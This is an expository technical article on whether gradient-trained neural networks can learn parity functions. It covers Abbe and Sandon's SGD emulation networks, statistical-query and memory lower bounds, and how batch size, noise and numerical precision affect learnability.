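Abbe and Sandon tested parity learning on pictures of 13 by 13 grids. Each square was black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares, so n = k = 169. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units by SGD, making 80 passes over 1,000 pictures. The network learned to label its training pictures correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. The training set was small and fixed, so the network could memorise it, but Abbe and Sandon did not expect fresh pictures at every step to change the outcome.

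Recurrent networks read a string bit by bit and keep a memory, so they can compute the full parity by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) reports that a small recurrent network, an LSTM with 16 units, learned the full parity of uniform 20-bit strings perfectly. The paper also recounts an experiment from OpenAI's published list of research problems, in which an LSTM failed on 100,000 random strings of 50 bits but succeeded when the lengths varied between 1 and 50. The paper's own longer runs, of up to 7.5 million steps, mixed strings with few ones and strings with many. Even on this easier mixture, failures became more common as the length rose from 20 to 100 bits.

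*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which SGD learns a long full parity. With n = 50, the hinge loss and batches of only 64, a fully connected network with three hidden layers learned the full parity from Rademacher starting weights. Adding Gaussian noise to these weights reduced accuracy, and more noise reduced it further. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 still allowed some learning at n = 50, but not for longer strings. Setting a fraction of the Rademacher weights to zero prevented learning, and so did drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

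The signal calculation implies that learning a random parity on 50 bits requires roughly 10¹⁵ examples. A run that succeeds with batches of 64 shows that, with the right starting weights, a single target can be much easier to learn than the average over all targets suggests. But such starting weights are unusual. According to Shoshani and Shamir, the full parity is in practice no easier for gradient methods to learn than smaller ones, and they and Abbe and colleagues have each proved that certain forms of training fail on the full parity when the initial weights are Gaussian.

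### From one gradient to a whole training run

The theorem applies to weights fixed before S is drawn. The initial weights meet this condition, but after the first step the weights depend slightly on S, and the bound no longer applies to them directly. This dependence could in principle build up over many steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Shamir that rules this out under the extra assumption that each gradient reaches the learner with an arbitrary error, which may be far smaller than machine precision. Under that assumption, a gradient method needs exponentially many steps. Like Kearns's oracle, the assumption allows worst-case errors, so it does not match SGD exactly.

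The theorem also concerns averages over all strings, while SGD with a small batch averages over only a few examples. Suppose b = 1 and the loss is ½(N(x) − y)². For a hidden unit that is active on x, with output weight u, the gradient for its input weights is (N(x) − y)·u·x, and the gradient for its bias is (N(x) − y)·u. If the bias gradient is not zero, dividing the input-weight gradient by it gives x. Anyone who knows the network's weights can then compute N(x) and work out y. A single-example gradient can therefore contain the complete example, so a series of them could supply the data for Gaussian elimination.

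Abbe and Sandon object to treating the 2017 theorem as a proof that SGD fails. They regard the theorem as strong intuition, but point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. SGD only subtracts those gradients from the weights, but they designed a network in which these subtractions are enough to learn any parity.

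## How can a network trained by SGD learn every parity?

Gaussian elimination needs a list of past examples, and a designer who can control how each SGD step changes the weights can use them to hold that list. This is possible because the weights last from one step to the next, even though SGD uses each example for a single update and then discards it. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, called SGD "memoryless" because it discards examples this way, and wrote that it seemed unlikely to make progress on parities, since one example carries very little information about S.

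### The theorem

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm learns a family of functions on n bits from random examples and predicts new labels with accuracy α. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that SGD with batch size 1 can then train some polynomial-size network to accuracy α, minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. Training uses the squared loss and takes polynomially many steps in n, and the initial weights can be computed in polynomial time.

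The starting weights depend on n and the algorithm, but not on the target function. Without that condition the theorem would be trivial, because a designer who knew S could start with a network that already computes χ_S. For parities, the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, and the same starting weights work for all 2ⁿ sets S.

The proof constructs an *emulation network*, whose starting weights make SGD carry out the other algorithm step by step. One part of the network does the computing and never changes. Another part is a memory, in which each bit is the sign of a weight. Both depend on an unusual activation, the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum:

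f(x) = x³ for x between −1 and 1, f(x) = 2 for x above 3/2, and f(x) = −2 for x below −3/2,

with a smooth rising curve in the gaps.

### The part that never changes

A polynomial-time learning algorithm can process each example with a circuit of polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. The emulation network has one unit for each gate, and the unit outputs +2 for a 1 and −2 for a 0.

An AND unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2. The result is 2 if both inputs are +2, and otherwise −2 or −6. An OR unit adds 2 instead, which gives 6, 2 or −2, and a NOT unit multiplies its input by −1. These results are all at least 2 in absolute value, where f is flat, so each unit outputs exactly +2 or −2.

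The flatness also keeps SGD from changing the weights. One factor in the gradient for a weight is the slope of f at the unit that the weight leads into. For these units the slope is 0, so the gradient is 0. For the same reason, no gradient passes back through the circuit to the units that feed it.

### One bit in the sign of a weight

A memory unit is a chain of weights w₁, w₂, …, w₆ from a constant signal of 2 to the network's output. Each of the first five weights leads to an intermediate unit that cubes the sum it receives. The stored bit is the sign of w₁, and the circuit reads it from the first intermediate unit, whose output has the same sign.

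After w₂ the chain splits into two branches, each with its own copies of w₃ to w₆. The plus branch raises the network's output, and the minus branch, whose last weight has the opposite sign, lowers it by the same amount. Each branch has a control unit, which the circuit sets to 0 to leave the branch open or to 2 to close it. At 2, the control unit's signal exactly cancels the signal coming down the chain, so the next unit receives 0. Since x³ and its slope are both 0 at x = 0, the closed branch adds nothing to the output and SGD changes none of its weights.

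An open plus branch adds this amount to the sum that enters the output unit:

C = (2w₁)²⁴³ · w₂⁸¹ · w₃²⁷ · w₄⁹ · w₅³ · w₆.

The exponents are powers of 3 because of the repeated cubing. The rate at which C changes with the weight wᵢ is therefore 3^(6−i)·C/wᵢ. Abbe and Sandon set the size of wᵢ to s·√3^(6−i), where s is a small number. Then 3^(6−i) equals wᵢ²/s², and the rate becomes

∂C/∂wᵢ = (C/s²)·wᵢ.

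Every weight on the open path now has a gradient proportional to itself, with the same factor.

Suppose that the network outputs +1 and the label is −1. The squared difference rises at a rate of 4 as the output rises, and the slope of x³ at 1 multiplies this by 3. With learning rate γ, an SGD step therefore replaces wᵢ by

wᵢ − 12γ·(C/s²)·wᵢ.

If γ = s²/(6C), this is wᵢ − 2wᵢ = −wᵢ, so every weight on the path changes sign, including the one that stores the bit. The same happens on the minus branch when the network outputs −1 and the label is +1.

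The unit still works after a flip. The two shared weights change sign together, as do the four weights on the open branch. Cubing preserves sign, so the sign changes cancel in pairs and the branch contributes the same amount as before.

The open branches also produce the network's output. The circuit always opens the same number of them, which Abbe and Sandon call m′, and chooses s so that each contributes 1/m′. Their contributions add up to +1 or −1, depending on whether the circuit opened plus or minus branches, and f leaves this sum unchanged. The number of stored bits that need to flip varies from step to step, so the network includes spare memory units solely to keep the number of open branches at m′.

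### Why the network outputs the opposite of its guess

When the output equals the label, the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient is 0 and no bit can flip. The network can therefore store an example only when its output is wrong. If it always output its best prediction, it would store only the examples it predicts wrongly, and an algorithm designed for random examples might not work on them. The circuit must also determine which bits to flip using only the input, because the label enters only through the loss.

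Abbe and Sandon solve both problems by attaching a random bit to each input. While the network is still collecting examples, the circuit treats this bit as a guess of the label. It opens the branches that would store the input with the guess, and makes the network output the opposite label. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, so SGD stores the example with its correct label. Otherwise, the output is right and nothing changes.

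The guess is right half the time for every example, so the stored examples are an unbiased random sample. The network needs about twice as many examples as the algorithm it emulates. A second random bit only supplies randomness to algorithms that use it.

### A run on three bits

For parities, Abbe and Sandon have the network store examples until every possible input is a sum of stored inputs, added bit by bit modulo 2. The network checks whether each new input is such a sum. If it is, the network outputs the sum of the corresponding labels modulo 2. Otherwise, it guesses the label and outputs the opposite of its guess.

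In this example, n = 3 and S = {1, 3}, so the label is the sum of the first and third bits modulo 2. The table shows one possible run, with labels and outputs written as 0 or 1.

| Step | Input | Sum of stored inputs? | Guess | Output | Label | Stored by SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 011 with label 1 |
| 3 | 101 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 101 with label 0 |
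| 4 | 110 | 011 + 101 | none | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 5 | 111 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 6 | 100 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 with label 1 |
| 7 | 001 | 101 + 100 | none | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | nothing |

After step 6 the three stored inputs generate all eight strings, so every later output is correct. The gradient is then 0 at every step, so further training does no harm. The network labels each new input by combining the labels of earlier inputs, without ever computing S.

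The memory stores up to n inputs of n bits with their labels in n(n + 1) bits, and a counter of about log₂(n + 1) bits records how many slots are full. For n = 3, the inputs and labels take 12 bits and the counter takes 2. If all these bits start at 0, step 2 flips three signs in the first slot, which goes from 0000 to 0111, and one in the counter.

Abbe and Sandon put the number of examples needed at about 2n. With r examples stored, a random input is new with probability 1 − 2^(r−n), and the network guesses right on half of the new inputs. Adding up the expected waiting times gives about 2n + 3 examples, or 123 for n = 60. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy comes at the end. With r examples stored, the network is right on a fraction ½ + 2^(r−n−1) of all strings. At n = 60, that is 50.05 per cent with 50 examples stored, 75 per cent with 59 and 100 per cent with 60.

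For parities, the network does not need the random bit. It can always guess 1, and so store only strings with label 1. These are enough because, if S is not empty, every string with label 0 is the sum of two strings with label 1. If S is empty, every label is 0, and the network's constant output of 0 is already correct.

### How much memory a parity learner needs

The emulation network's memory is large compared with the n bits that are enough to specify S. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved that any learner that sees a stream of random examples and has less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to find a random parity. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) gives the number as at least 2^(n/25). Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured a bound of this kind in 2015.

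The table compares some learners for n = 1,000.

| Learner | Memory (bits) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every set in turn | about 1,000 | exponentially many |
| Any learner below Raz's bound | under 40,000 | exponentially many |
| Elimination with a compact table | about 250,000 | polynomially many |
| Emulation network | about 1,001,000 | about 2,000 |

The compact method, which Raz describes, keeps its equations in a form whose first columns are an identity matrix. It does not need to store those columns, and the rest takes up at most about n²/4 bits.

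Raz's proof treats each possible content of the memory as a state, so a memory of cn² bits has 2^(cn²) states. Suppose for simplicity that each state is a list of equations about S. To reach one particular list of n/5 equations, the learner must receive strings that bring it closer to that list. A random string does so with probability exponentially small in n, and this must happen a number of times proportional to n, so the chance of ever reaching that list is about 2^(−c′n²) for some constant c′ > 0. If c is small enough, the learner is unlikely to reach any such list, even counting all 2^(cn²) states. Most of the proof reduces arbitrary memory contents to lists of this kind.

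The theorem puts no limit on computation between examples, so it covers SGD, whose only memory is the weights. Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, the 2020 conference version of their paper, conclude that a network needs more weights to learn parities than to compute them. If each weight holds on the order of log n bits, a network with far fewer than n²/log n weights cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. Computing a parity takes at most about 4n weights, because one unit can count the ones in S and k + 1 others can compute the zigzag. For n = 10,000 that is 40,000 weights, or 1.3 million bits at 32 bits each. This is below Raz's bound of 4 million bits, so no way of updating those weights from a stream of fresh examples can find a random parity in a feasible time.

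The bound assumes that the learner sees each example once. If SGD goes through a training set repeatedly, the set is additional storage that the bound does not count. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a weaker bound that Garg, Raz and Tal proved for learners that pass over the examples twice. If their memory grows more slowly than n^1.5, these learners need at least 2^(c√n) examples, for some constant c > 0. A similar limit applies to sparse parities once k grows a little faster than log n/log log n, where learners need either more than linear memory or more than polynomially many examples.

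### How much noise the construction survives

The memory unit described above relies on exact arithmetic, because a closed branch has no effect only when two signals cancel to exactly 0. If the weights were slightly off, a small signal would get through, SGD would move the weights a little further off, and the errors could grow faster and faster.

Abbe and Sandon therefore designed another memory unit for noisy training. Its activation is exactly 0 for inputs smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, so small errors in the cancellation disappear. The network writes each unit at most once, so errors don't build up over repeated flips. Instead of guessing while it collects examples, the network always outputs ½, which is wrong whether the label is +1 or −1.

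The label then determines how SGD changes the weights. An output of ½ is too low by ½ if the label is +1 and too high by 1½ if it is −1, so the gradient is three times as large in the second case and has the opposite sign. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that a label of +1 adds w to each weight w on the path, giving 2w, and a label of −1 subtracts 3w, giving −2w. A unit therefore has three states, with weights of w if SGD has not changed them, 2w after a label of +1, and −2w after a label of −1.

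There is one such unit for every combination of a step, an input position and a bit value. At step 5, an input that starts with a 1 opens the unit for step 5, position 1 and value 1, and leaves the corresponding unit for value 0 closed. For 70 examples of 60 bits, this takes 2 × 60 × 70 = 8,400 units. When the network has collected enough examples, the circuit reads them all back and solves the equations.

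With this design, the theorem still holds if every weight receives an error of up to 1/(n²t) at every step, where t is the number of examples. Errors this size shrink only polynomially with n, and they are enough to prevent any SQ algorithm from learning parities. SGD's success here therefore does not depend on infinitely precise weights.

The constants are much less encouraging than the growth rates. The proof needs the errors in each weight to total less than about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ over the whole run, and errors of 1/(n²t) per step are guaranteed to meet this condition only when n is above about 10²³. The learning rate is a constant, about 2 × 10⁸³. The errors are added after the gradient is multiplied by the learning rate, so errors in the gradient itself must be smaller by that factor.

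The noise discussed so far is in the weights. Wrong labels are a separate problem, because the emulation network can do no better than the algorithm it emulates, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities from noisy labels.

With more noise in the weights, SGD fails on parities whatever the network. Abbe and Sandon considered a network with m weights in which the loss never changes faster than a rate B as any weight changes, with similar limits on its second and third derivatives. They blurred the starting weights with Gaussian noise at least sixteen times as wide as the largest change that one example can make to a weight, and added further noise at every step. After T steps, the accuracy on a random parity exceeds one half by at most about

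115·T·m⁴B²γ²/n,

plus terms that are negligible for long strings and well-behaved networks. The reason is that a single example only shifts a wide cloud of possible weights slightly. Averaged over the cloud, examples labelled by a random parity shift it almost exactly as examples with coin-flip labels would.

Training with a smaller learning rate normally takes proportionally more steps. If T is 1/γ, the bound becomes 115·m⁴B²γ/n, which goes to 0 as γ does, even though the noise added at each step can be much smaller than the step itself. The bound is of little use for realistic training. For 10,000 weights, strings of 1,000 bits and B = 1, it keeps accuracy within one percentage point of guessing only when γ is below about 10⁻¹⁷. It also doesn't conflict with the emulation network, which changes weights by their own size or more in a single step. For changes that large, the formula gives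 a number far above 1, so it places no limit on accuracy.

### Changing only a few weights per step

Some training methods update only some of the weights at each step. *Block-coordinate descent*, for example, updates one block at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that such methods fail on random parities if the number of weights changed per step grows more slowly than n/log n, each weight holds on the order of log n bits, and there are at most 2^(n/24) steps.

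The limit comes from how much information a step can record. Changing one weight records which weight changed and its new value, which takes on the order of log n bits. With fewer than about n/log n changes, a step records fewer than n bits, so it cannot save the whole input. A label is of little use without its input, because both labels of a random input are equally likely to anyone who does not know S.

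This differs from Raz's bound, which limits total memory but lets the learner rewrite all of it at every step. Here the memory may be any polynomial size, and only the rate of writing is limited. The limit is close to the best possible. The noise-tolerant network writes n memory units per example, with five weights each, and Abbe and Sandon state that storing several bits in each weight would reduce the number of changes proportionally.

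### A computer written into weights

One objection is that this is hardly deep learning, because the designer puts Gaussian elimination into the starting weights and uses SGD to write to memory. Abbe and Sandon's own results support this description. They prove that training a network with noisy SGD is *P-complete*, by which they mean that training can carry out any polynomial-time computation on a stream of examples.

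NeurIPS accepted *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) and published its reviews, several of which raise this objection. One reviewer praises the result but doubts that it applies to the networks people use, because the structure of the paper's network is so complex. Another questions the word "universal", since the network depends on the algorithm to be emulated. A third asks for an experiment.

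The original construction is too large to run as an experiment. The repeated cubing makes each branch's contribution so small that the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ open branches to produce an output of 1. The learning rate at that size is about 10⁷⁵. The network still counts as polynomial in size because 10⁷⁹ does not grow with n. Abbe and Sandon note that an activation with the power 11/9 instead of 3 would reduce the number of open branches needed to about 1,000.

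The complaint about universality has a formal answer. For any constant c, a single network can learn every family that some algorithm learns with at most nᶜ examples and nᶜ steps of computation per example. The network emulates a procedure that lists all programs up to log log n bits long, trains them in parallel, tests them on fresh examples and keeps the most accurate. This is universal only as n goes to infinity. At n = 1,000,000, the list contains only programs of at most four bits. A program of 1,000 bits, which is short for Gaussian elimination, appears only when n reaches 2^(2^1000).

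Abbe and Sandon call their design choices "in many ways unreasonable" and note that running the learning algorithm directly would be far more efficient. They also sketch a less extreme design with a lower learning rate. Each memory value would start at a local maximum of the loss, so that a slight push in either direction would send it to its final value over many steps. The network would do nothing on most examples, to give each value time to settle.

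Abbe and Sandon argue that the result matters for proofs, writing that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints". A proof that SGD cannot learn parities has to assume something that the emulation network violates, and assuming polynomial network size and a polynomial number of steps is not enough. Noise in the weights and a limit on the changes per step are two assumptions that suffice. Abbe and Sandon prove that averaging each gradient over a large batch, with a little noise, also suffices, although *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that sufficiently precise gradients restore the positive result at any batch size. Abbe and Sandon name typical architectures and initialisations as the natural next thing to study, since a random start also excludes a network that begins with an elimination program in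 its weights.

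## Which forms of gradient descent does the statistical query bound cover?

Kearns's theorem covers learners that see the data only through averages, each with an arbitrary error. Gradient descent on population gradients nearly fits that description, since each entry of the gradient is an average over the whole input distribution. SGD on single examples does not fit it, and the emulation network relies on that difference to learn every parity. Ordinary training falls between the two because it averages over a batch and computes with limited precision. Whether the theorem applies depends on the batch size and on the gradients' precision and kind of error.

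### Gradient descent as a series of queries

On one example, the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is a function of the string x and its label y. Kearns's oracle averages such functions over the input distribution. Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* therefore counts a run of T steps on a network with m weights as mT queries.

The match needs two more conditions. Queries must return bounded values, so training has to clip every derivative to some range from −A to A. The averages must also contain an error, because exact averages can reveal the labels of individual strings. Abbe and Sandon study a version of gradient descent that has both features. At each step, every weight w becomes

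w − γ·(average clipped derivative over all inputs) + z,

where γ is the learning rate and z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

This noise is random, whereas Kearns's oracle can return the least helpful error within its tolerance. Boix-Adserà shows that the two are closely related. Suppose a learner makes q queries and each reply carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. An extra error much smaller than s/q shifts each reply's distribution by much less than 1/q of its standard deviation, so all q shifts together barely change the distribution of the replies. A learner that succeeds with Gaussian noise would therefore also succeed with Kearns's oracle at a tolerance somewhat below s/q, if it added the Gaussian noise to the replies itself. For parities, Kearns's theorem rules this out unless q or 1/s is enormous.

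### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon prove a stronger bound without going through Kearns's oracle. It depends on the *cross-predictability* of the family of targets. To compute this, draw two targets F and F′ independently from the family, square their correlation, and average over the draws:

CP = average over F and F′ of (average over x of F(x)·F′(x))².

Two random parities have correlation 1 if their sets coincide, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and 0 otherwise. Their cross-predictability is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, the lowest possible value for any family under uniform inputs. For random parities on exactly k positions it is 1/C(n, k), or 1/161,700 when n = 100 and k = 3. If the target is known in advance, the cross-predictability is 1.

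The SQ dimension measures something similar, but it depends on the size of the largest collection of nearly uncorrelated functions, however rare they are in the family. Abbe and Sandon give the example of a family that combines the 2ⁿ parities with about 2^(n²) functions that each agree with the first bit on all but n strings. The SQ dimension is at least 2ⁿ, but a random member of this family almost certainly belongs to the second group, so a learner that outputs x₁ is nearly always right. The cross-predictability is close to 1, which reflects how easy the problem is.

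However, a family with high cross-predictability can still be hard to learn. Boix-Adserà describes a family in which half the functions are parities and the other half equal −1 on every string but one. Two random members both come from the second half a quarter of the time, so the cross-predictability is about ¼, but the parities remain just as hard to learn.

### The bound for noisy gradient descent

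Abbe and Sandon prove that, when each gradient averages over b fresh examples, the accuracy on a random target after training is at most

½ + (J/σ)·(1/b + CP)^(1/4).

For population gradients, the 1/b term disappears. J, called the *junk flow*, is the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the length of the average gradient in a run whose labels are coin flips. It does not depend on the target and is at most γTA√m.

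The proof compares the real run with this imaginary run on coin-flip labels, in which the network learns nothing about the target and is right about half the time. At each step, the average updates of the two runs differ by some distance d. Because both updates include Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of any outcome of that step differs between the runs by at most d/(2σ). The sum of these bounds over all steps limits how far the real run's accuracy can rise above one half.

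For parities, d is the length of the part of the gradient that depends on S. Its typical size for a random S is at most A√m/2^(n/2), by the same Fourier argument that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used in 2017. That theorem applied only to weights fixed before S is drawn, but here the argument works at every step, because the weights of the imaginary run never depend on S. Adding up T steps, the accuracy is at most about

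½ + γTA√m / (2σ·2^(n/2)).

Abbe and Sandon state the parity case in terms of n alone. Their result covers any network of polynomial size, with any starting weights, trained for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps with a learning rate and clipping range A of at most 2^(n/10) each and noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10). For all large enough n, such training does not reach an accuracy of ½ + 2^(−n/10) on a random parity. Under these conditions, the numerator in the formula above is at most 2^(0.3n)·√m and σ is at least 2^(−0.05n), so the excess over one half is at most about √m·2^(−0.15n).

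For example, if a network has a million weights and trains for a million steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and derivatives clipped at 1, noise with a standard deviation of one millionth per step is enough to keep its accuracy within half a percentage point of guessing when n = 100. When n = 60, the same guarantee needs a standard deviation of about 0.9 per step, which would overwhelm any ordinary training. The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee for long strings but a nearly useless one at the lengths people have used in experiments.

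The same reasoning applies to sparse parities. When the noise and the other quantities are polynomial in n, gradient descent on population gradients can learn a random parity on k positions only if k stays bounded as n grows. Abbe and Sandon note that small networks do learn such parities when k is fixed.

They also explain why the theorem needs each of its limits:

- Without a limit on the number of weights, a designer could build a separate section of the network for every possible S.
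- With unlimited steps, the weights could wander until they happened to compute the target.
- A huge learning rate or huge derivatives could magnify a tiny signal.
- Without noise, a designer could start some weights at a local maximum of the loss, so that the slightest push in one direction would grow over time.

### Noise in gradients and noise in labels

This theorem adds noise to the updates and assumes that every label is correct, so its noise is different from the wrong labels that make Gaussian elimination fail.

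For n = 100, a noise variance of 2^(−n/10) is about 0.001, which is a standard deviation of about 1/32. If this much Gaussian noise were added to labels of +1 and −1, a learner could round each label to the nearer value, almost never make a mistake, and then use elimination as usual. The same amount of noise in the gradient makes gradient descent fail because the part of the gradient that depends on S is even smaller.

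### What happens with smaller batches

The general bound weakens as the batch size b shrinks because of its 1/b term. With b = 1 the bracket is at least 1, so the bound allows any accuracy once J exceeds σ/2. It must allow this because SGD on single examples can learn every parity, even with a little noise.

The bound also becomes useless as b shrinks, long before b reaches 1. For the run with a million weights and J = 10⁷, the formula rules out perfect accuracy only for batches of more than 10²⁹ examples, even if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This proof doesn't work for smaller batches, but that doesn't show whether they help.

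*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, by Abbe, Sandon and three colleagues, gives a much sharper account, with limited precision in place of the Gaussian noise. At each step, SGD takes b fresh examples, clips each derivative to the range from −1 to 1, averages over the batch and rounds every entry to a multiple of ρ. A value near the midpoint between two multiples may be rounded either way, and the learner has to succeed whichever way it goes. The rounding changes each entry by at most ¾ρ.

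The results depend on how b compares with ρ. T is again the number of steps, m is the number of weights, δ is a small failure probability and C is a constant.

| Batch size and precision | What training can achieve |
|---|---|
| bρ < 1/8 | For any efficient learner that uses examples, some polynomial-size network trained by SGD is about as accurate |
| bρ² > C·log(Tm/δ) | No network, from any starting weights, does better than an SQ algorithm |
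| Anything between | Unknown |

In every case, SGD on a suitable network is at least as powerful as an SQ algorithm, and the open question is how much more powerful it can be.

The second row follows from the size of the sampling error. A batch average typically differs from the population average by about 1/√b, so once bρ² is large enough, the difference is much smaller than ρ for all Tm gradient entries of the run at once. An SQ algorithm can then use population averages in place of batch averages and carry out the same training with Tm queries at tolerance ρ/8, so Kearns's theorem applies to every network.

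### Getting one example out of batch averages

The first row is more surprising, because averaging seems to destroy the individual examples that Gaussian elimination needs. The proof recovers them with a procedure called SAMPLE-EXTRACT, which relies on rounding. If a query returns 0 or 1 on each example, its average over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding a reply that is off by less than 1/(2b) to the nearest multiple gives the exact average.

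The procedure treats an example as a string of n + 1 symbols, with the label first, and looks for a prefix that only one example in the batch shares. At each round it draws a fresh batch and requests several averages from it:

- the share of examples that begin with the current prefix;
- for each later position, the share that begin with the prefix and have a 1 at that position.

If no example matches the prefix, the procedure tries another batch. If several match, it extends the prefix by one symbol, choosing 0 or 1 with probability proportional to the number of matching examples that have that symbol next. If exactly one matches, the remaining averages are all 0 or 1/b, and the procedure reads the rest of that example from them.

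The table shows a possible run with b = 4, n = 3 and S = {1, 3}. For example, the string 1110 stands for the input 110 with label 1.

| Round | Prefix | Batch | Matches | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1110, 1011, 0101, 0000 | 4, of which 2 start with 1 | extends the prefix to 1 (probability ½) |
| 2 | 1 | 1100, 0010, 0111, 1001 | 2, of which 1 continues with 1 | extends the prefix to 11 (probability ½) |
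| 3 | 11 | 1011, 1110, 0101, 0000 | 1 | reads off 1110 |

In the third round, the true averages are ¼ for the prefix, ¼ for a 1 in the third position and 0 for a 1 in the fourth. Replies of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.11 would still round to the right values. Because the procedure chooses each new symbol in proportion to the counts, the example it returns has the same distribution as an ordinary random example.

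For uniform inputs and batches of b = 256 examples, each new symbol halves the expected number of matches, and extracting one example takes about ten batches on average. Extracting 70 examples, enough for Gaussian elimination on 60 bits, would take about 700 batches containing about 180,000 examples in total. A statistical query algorithm with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 10¹² queries for the same problem.

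A network can obtain these averages from its own gradients. Let φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … be the functions to average, and write the labels as 0 and 1. Suppose the network outputs

1 − w₁φ₁(x) − w₂φ₂(x) − …,

with all these weights starting at 0. It then outputs 1 for every string. With the loss ½(output − label)², examples with label 1 contribute no gradient, and each example with label 0 contributes −φⱼ(x) to the entry for wⱼ. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the weight wⱼ equals the batch average of φⱼ(x), counting only examples with label 0. A network that starts by outputting 0 collects the averages for label 1 in the same way. The full construction alternates between the two, reserves new weights for every round and uses fixed subnetworks to compute the next query from the stored replies.

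The procedure works only because all the averages in a round come from the same batch. If the third round used a different batch for each average, the averages would come from different groups of examples and could not be combined to recover any single example. Yang's "honest" oracle draws a new sample for every yes-or-no query, and learning parities with it still requires exponentially many examples. Gradient descent, like the procedure, uses a shared batch, since a gradient has an entry for every weight and all of them are computed on the same batch.

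### A batch of 256 at a precision of 0.001

With ρ = 0.001 and b = 256, bρ is 0.256, about twice the limit of 0.125, so the first row of the table does not apply. If the network has a million weights and trains for 10,000 steps with δ = 0.01, the logarithm in the second row is about 28, whereas bρ² is 0.000256. Even if C were 1, the batch would be about 100,000 times too small for that row to apply.

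This setting therefore falls in the unresolved range. At a precision of 0.001, SGD can match any efficient learner with batches of up to 124 examples, and the SQ limit applies to batches of about 28 million or more if C is 1. The theorem does not specify C, and Hoeffding's inequality, the usual way to estimate sampling errors, suggests a value above 100, which would raise that threshold to billions of examples.

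The setting misses the first row by only a constant factor. Extracting examples from batches of 256 requires replies accurate to within about 0.00195, and the gradient errors here are at most 0.00075. But the step that turns queries into gradients makes the requirement four times stricter, about 0.00049. A more careful construction might well cover this case too.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers store gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, so the rounding error is proportional to the size of the number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a number near 1 and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a number near 10⁻⁶. A very small gradient entry can therefore be far more precise than rounding to multiples of a fixed ρ would allow.

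But adding numbers of different sizes loses precision. If an entry is the sum of a large part that does not depend on S and a tiny part that does, the rounding error scales with the large part and may erase the tiny one. The same thing happens when a small update is added to a weight near 1. Errors also accumulate as the computer sums over a batch, so no single value of ρ describes a floating-point run. The theorem assumes gradients are clipped to a fixed range partly to avoid this problem, since a precision means little without a scale.

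As a rough guide, one can still treat the error for numbers near 1 as ρ. The table does this for three common formats, again with C = 1, a million weights and 10,000 steps. The last, bfloat16, uses 16 bits but has a wider range and keeps fewer digits than the standard 16-bit format.

| Format | ρ | SGD can match any efficient learner if b is below | SQ limit applies if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
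| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 2.1 million | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 256 | 116 million |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 32 | 1.8 million |

In 32-bit arithmetic, SGD could in principle match any efficient learner even with the batches of about a million examples that Jiang and colleagues used for noisy parities. With the shorter formats, typical batches of a few hundred or a few thousand are mostly in the unresolved range. None of these batch sizes is close to the range where the SQ limit applies, so the SQ bound alone does not prove that ordinary training must fail on parities.

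The first row of the theorem guarantees only that some network exists, with starting weights designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training succeeds. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* stresses that its networks look nothing like those in current practice, and suggests that even mild restrictions on the starting weights might severely reduce what SGD can learn.

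### Training on a fixed set of examples

The results so far assume fresh examples at every step, but training usually reuses a fixed set. The same paper covers the case in which every step uses the whole set. With N examples, gradient descent can match any learner that uses N examples if the precision ρ is below 1/(8N). For parities on 60 bits, 70 examples are enough, so a precision of 0.0017 would be enough too. A suitable network could therefore carry out Gaussian elimination by full-batch gradient descent, with no randomness in its updates.

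The limit in the other direction is much weaker for a fixed set of examples. It applies only when Nρ² exceeds a constant times Tm·log(1/ρ), so the number of examples it requires grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of steps, rather than with their logarithm. This is because each gradient depends on weights that earlier gradients from the same examples have shaped, so the proof has to allow for every query that the training might make. With a precision of 0.001, a million weights and 10,000 steps, the limit would apply only above about 7 × 10¹⁶ examples. It is unknown whether gradient descent on a fixed set can match every learner at a constant precision if the network and the number of steps can grow polynomially.

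### The stronger reading of the bound

People often summarise the theory more strongly, saying that gradient training cannot learn parities in polynomial time, whatever the architecture, initialisation or batch size. The usual argument is that, for a typical S, the part of the gradient that depends on S is about 2^(n/2) times smaller than the sampling noise, so polynomially many steps cannot recover it.

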